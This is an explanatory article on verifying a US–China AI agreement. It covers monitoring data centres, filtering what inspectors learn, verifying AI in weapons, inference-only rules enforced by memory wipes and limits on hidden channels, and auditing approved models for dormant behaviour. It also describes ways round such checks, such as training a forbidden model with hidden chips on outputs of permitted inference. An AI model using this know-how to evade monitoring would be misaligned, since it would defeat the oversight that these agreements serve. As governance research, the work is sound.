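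The article argues that AI makes the conflict worse. It considers a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing and which buildings are used for military work. Better analysis would help the monitor find forbidden runs, but also extract secrets from data that looked innocent. Limiting the data would leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more intrusive checks. The article therefore argues for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed, and that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else.

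The designers of inspection systems reply that the verifier never has to receive the secrets. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an arrangement much like Cankaya's, in which software can run any analysis on the text, but only on a small sample and inside a secure environment. Only a signed verdict leaves that environment.

This answer is good for the contents of the records but less convincing for the flow of hashes. A verifier who receives hashes continuously can see when the data centre is busy, unless the prover pads the traffic with dummy messages. The verifier can also keep whatever it receives and analyse it years later with better tools, which helps it learn old secrets as well as catch old violations.

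Filtering what inspectors learn is hardly possible for the evidence that covers the other gaps. An engineer can't reduce her explanation of why her team ran an experiment to two bits of data, and an inspector can't forget the layout of a building. Cryptography can protect the secrets in a customer's email much better than those in a conversation, but the verifier needs the conversation to judge intent. War on the Rocks describes it as conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state, even for inspecting the computing itself.

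### Weapons and other devices that move

Secrecy is most restrictive where AI runs in a weapon. Harack and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement by how well the parties could verify them now and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
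| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A data centre stays in one place and has a limited number of cables, which inspectors can tap. A drone carries its own chip, may work without any connection, and might not come back. Its crew could also load different software after the inspector leaves. Sealed hardware that runs only approved programs and keeps a log might solve some of these problems.

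The political barrier would remain even if such hardware worked. A rule that a person must approve each shot concerns how the weapon behaves in combat, so an inspector checking it would have to learn what the sensors detect and how the weapon chooses among targets. An enemy could use that information to defeat the weapon. No army is likely to allow such an inspection, or to accept a device in its weapons that a rival helped to design. Harack and colleagues expect rules on weapons to stay politically difficult even with the most suitable verification methods. They are more hopeful about data centres, although they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use those for secret work too.

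### Allowing only inference

Governments could also choose rules that require less judgment to check. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every way, until 2040. Under this plan, as described in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), governments would first verify that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, and verify training later.

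The main argument for this order is that it gives the verifier less to do. The verifier mainly has to match sampled replies to models on the approved list, and nobody has to sort experiments by purpose or search billions of training documents. The hardest judgement, whether a model is safe enough to approve, is needed only once for each model and can take months. Auditors looking for dormant behaviour can also examine a model that is no longer changing. If the parties also wanted to ban particular uses, inspectors would still have to read requests and infer what they were for.

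Inference-only rules could also be enforced with some crude physical measures. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before anyone could move them to the servers that customers use. It also suggests recomputing outputs to cut hidden channels to less than 0.01 per cent of their original capacity, too little to smuggle out the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way round, unless AI greatly sped up the research, and governments could use that time to improve their verification tools.

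Speed matters because an agreement might come suddenly. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster, and says the technology to verify China's side of a deal doesn't exist yet. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Tools that could verify inference would let the data centres reopen for customers.

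Those tools need a lot of work. The developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, report that Amodo Design graded the 17 engineering projects that the plan's approach requires and found four active and the rest either not started or not on track. Amodo was uncertain about memory wipes. An early test took about 24 hours to wipe one rack, instead of the few minutes the proposal requires, and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model.

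Lui supports continued work on inference verification, but objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into it. She thinks verified training is arguably harder, but would allow some training to continue within agreed limits. A developer might then have to prove that it trained a model with agreed code and data, an example given in Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. To check this, a verifier would need to replay training and judge the contents of the data, with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

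The choice affects how long an agreement could last. If governments can verify only a complete halt, they will have to either keep the halt or allow unverified training as soon as somebody has a good reason to train a model. For example, auditors might find a dormant behaviour in an approved model, and under a halt the developer could not train it away. Researchers also could not build safer models by leaving dangerous data out of training.

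Inference is also becoming harder to separate from training. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers may use growing amounts of inference as part of training. A company could have an approved model attempt a million mathematics problems, then keep the successful solutions and train another model on them. Every attempt would pass a check for permitted inference. If the company then trained on the solutions using hidden chips, the monitored data centre would have done much of the computation for a forbidden training run. An inference-only agreement would therefore need to limit where large collections of outputs may go and provide for a search for chips that could train on them.

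Systems for replaying training have so far handled models with a few billion weights. If governments don't fund larger tests until inference verification is running, the halt on training will have to last until those tests succeed. Signatories will have more reason to leave or cheat with each year of the halt.
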